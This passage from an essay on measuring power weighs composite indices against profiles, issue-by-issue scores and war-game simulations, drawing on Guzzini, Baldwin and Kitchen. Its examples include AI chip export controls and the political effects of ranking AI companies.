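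Guzzini rejects even this comparison. He responds to the political scientist William Wohlforth, who described the United States as having a decisive lead in every component of power. Guzzini argues that a resource has no fixed value, since a state can't use its army against its friends as it would against its enemies. He also argues that a state's power depends greatly on whether others accept its authority, and gives the example that the most powerful police force is one that doesn't need to carry guns.

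Having more of a resource can make an actor weaker, contrary to what all these rules assume. Baldwin notes that having nuclear weapons makes it harder for a country to get one of its citizens elected UN Secretary-General.

Guzzini is right that a lead on every listed dimension doesn't guarantee power in every relationship. Luxembourg, for example, can veto a European Union tax law, which the United States can't do. But few people who rank the United States above Luxembourg are thinking of tax law, and the ranking holds for most other disputes. The objection matters more for actors with similar scores.

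When no actor leads on every measure, the builder can publish the range of ranks each actor gets under all plausible weights. If every weight may lie anywhere from 10 to 25 percent, the invented state, chip supplier and AI developer can each come first or last, so the data alone don't determine their order. A table of real countries might show that one is always in the top two and another is anywhere from fifth to twelfth.

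Welsch suggests calculating many indices with different scales and rules and counting how many show an improvement. If all of them do, the result is fairly secure. If 70 percent do, the chance that the improvement is real isn't necessarily 70 percent, because the share depends on which indices the builder chose.

A profile avoids the choice of weights by listing the scores for each dimension side by side. It would show that the supplier's position depends on a chokepoint and the state's largely on authority. Readers who need to choose between actors will still have to weigh the dimensions themselves, and with forty indicators for fifty actors they would have 2,000 entries to consider.

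Scores for a single issue lose less information than an overall score, because the resources involved have more in common. Baldwin accepts rough rankings within one issue area, provided readers are more sceptical of rankings for broader areas. Kitchen also recommends studying one issue at a time. He thinks adding up components works best for economic, financial and technological issues, where most of them have a price. It works less well for military power, because the value of ships relative to satellites depends on the war.

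His method asks four questions about each issue. Applied to the question of who could stop a rival from getting advanced AI chips, they might go like this:

1. How does the resource produce an effect? A government with authority over the maker of EUV scanners can refuse to license their export to the rival.
2. What kind of advantage matters? One refusal can be enough, so holding an irreplaceable position matters more than having the largest industry.
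3. Which statistic fits? The time a buyer would need to replace the supplier is better than the supplier's revenue.
4. Are there good data? Market shares are public, but many contracts and refusals are secret, so a study that began with the available figures would be likely to measure the wrong thing.

Such a study shows who has an advantage, but not what they can do with it. For that, Kitchen recommends simulations such as war games, in which people play the actors and respond to one another. He argues that decision-makers often judge their position correctly but overestimate what it will achieve, because they underestimate the other side's ingenuity and determination. Playing several rounds can also show whether a strong actor loses interest while a weaker one persists, which counts of resources miss, as they did with Hanoi.

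Simulations also have weaknesses. Officials playing the Chinese government may behave as they imagine it would, and no player bears real losses. A different group may get a different result, and few governments could afford to repeat a large exercise often enough to measure how much the results vary. Simulations are better for discovering a response that nobody had considered than for estimating how likely it is.

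### The case for keeping an index

People use a total even when nobody publishes one. An official with time to visit only three of ten governments has to decide which matter most, and will weigh their money, armies and technology without writing the weights down. Guzzini quotes the scholar Hedley Bull, who conceded that nobody can measure power precisely but thought the idea of overall power was "one we cannot do without".

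A published index at least lets others see and dispute its weights. It applies the same formula to friends and enemies, and outsiders can correct it. Correlates of War could fix its figure for the Russian army because the mistake was in one identifiable entry, and readers of the AI Industrial Vulnerability Index can recalculate its final score. Kitchen would prefer an impressionistic picture of many kinds of power. That would probably be more accurate, but a reader who thought it overrated one country would have no specific number to challenge.

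Some research also couldn't be done if power had to be measured separately for each issue. The 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528 pairs, and a historian who wants to compare them over a century can't study each pair separately for every year. Kitchen accepts aggregate power as a baseline for building theories and mainly criticises its use in choosing policies.

A single score can distract people from what power means. Kitchen compares a power dashboard to a fitness tracker, which lets people stop thinking about what it means to be healthy and focus on their step count. He doubts that disclaimers help much.

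A widely accepted score can also change politics directly, because people hold the powerful responsible. Guzzini gives two examples from American foreign policy. When the system of fixed exchange rates broke down, a supposed decline in American power gave the United States an excuse for not acting. The scholar Susan Strange objected that it still had the power to act and that its interests had changed. Thirty years later, writers argued that its unmatched power gave it a duty to intervene abroad and should exempt it from rules that bound others.

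An index of AI companies could have similar effects. A company near the top would face demands to explain what it does with its power, while one near the bottom could say it was only following the market. Both would have a reason to lobby over the weights. Roberts and colleagues argue that an index has to be mathematically meaningful, useful for the decision at hand, and accepted as legitimate by the society that uses it. A company that lost a contract or faced a new rule because of its score could reasonably ask who chose the weights.
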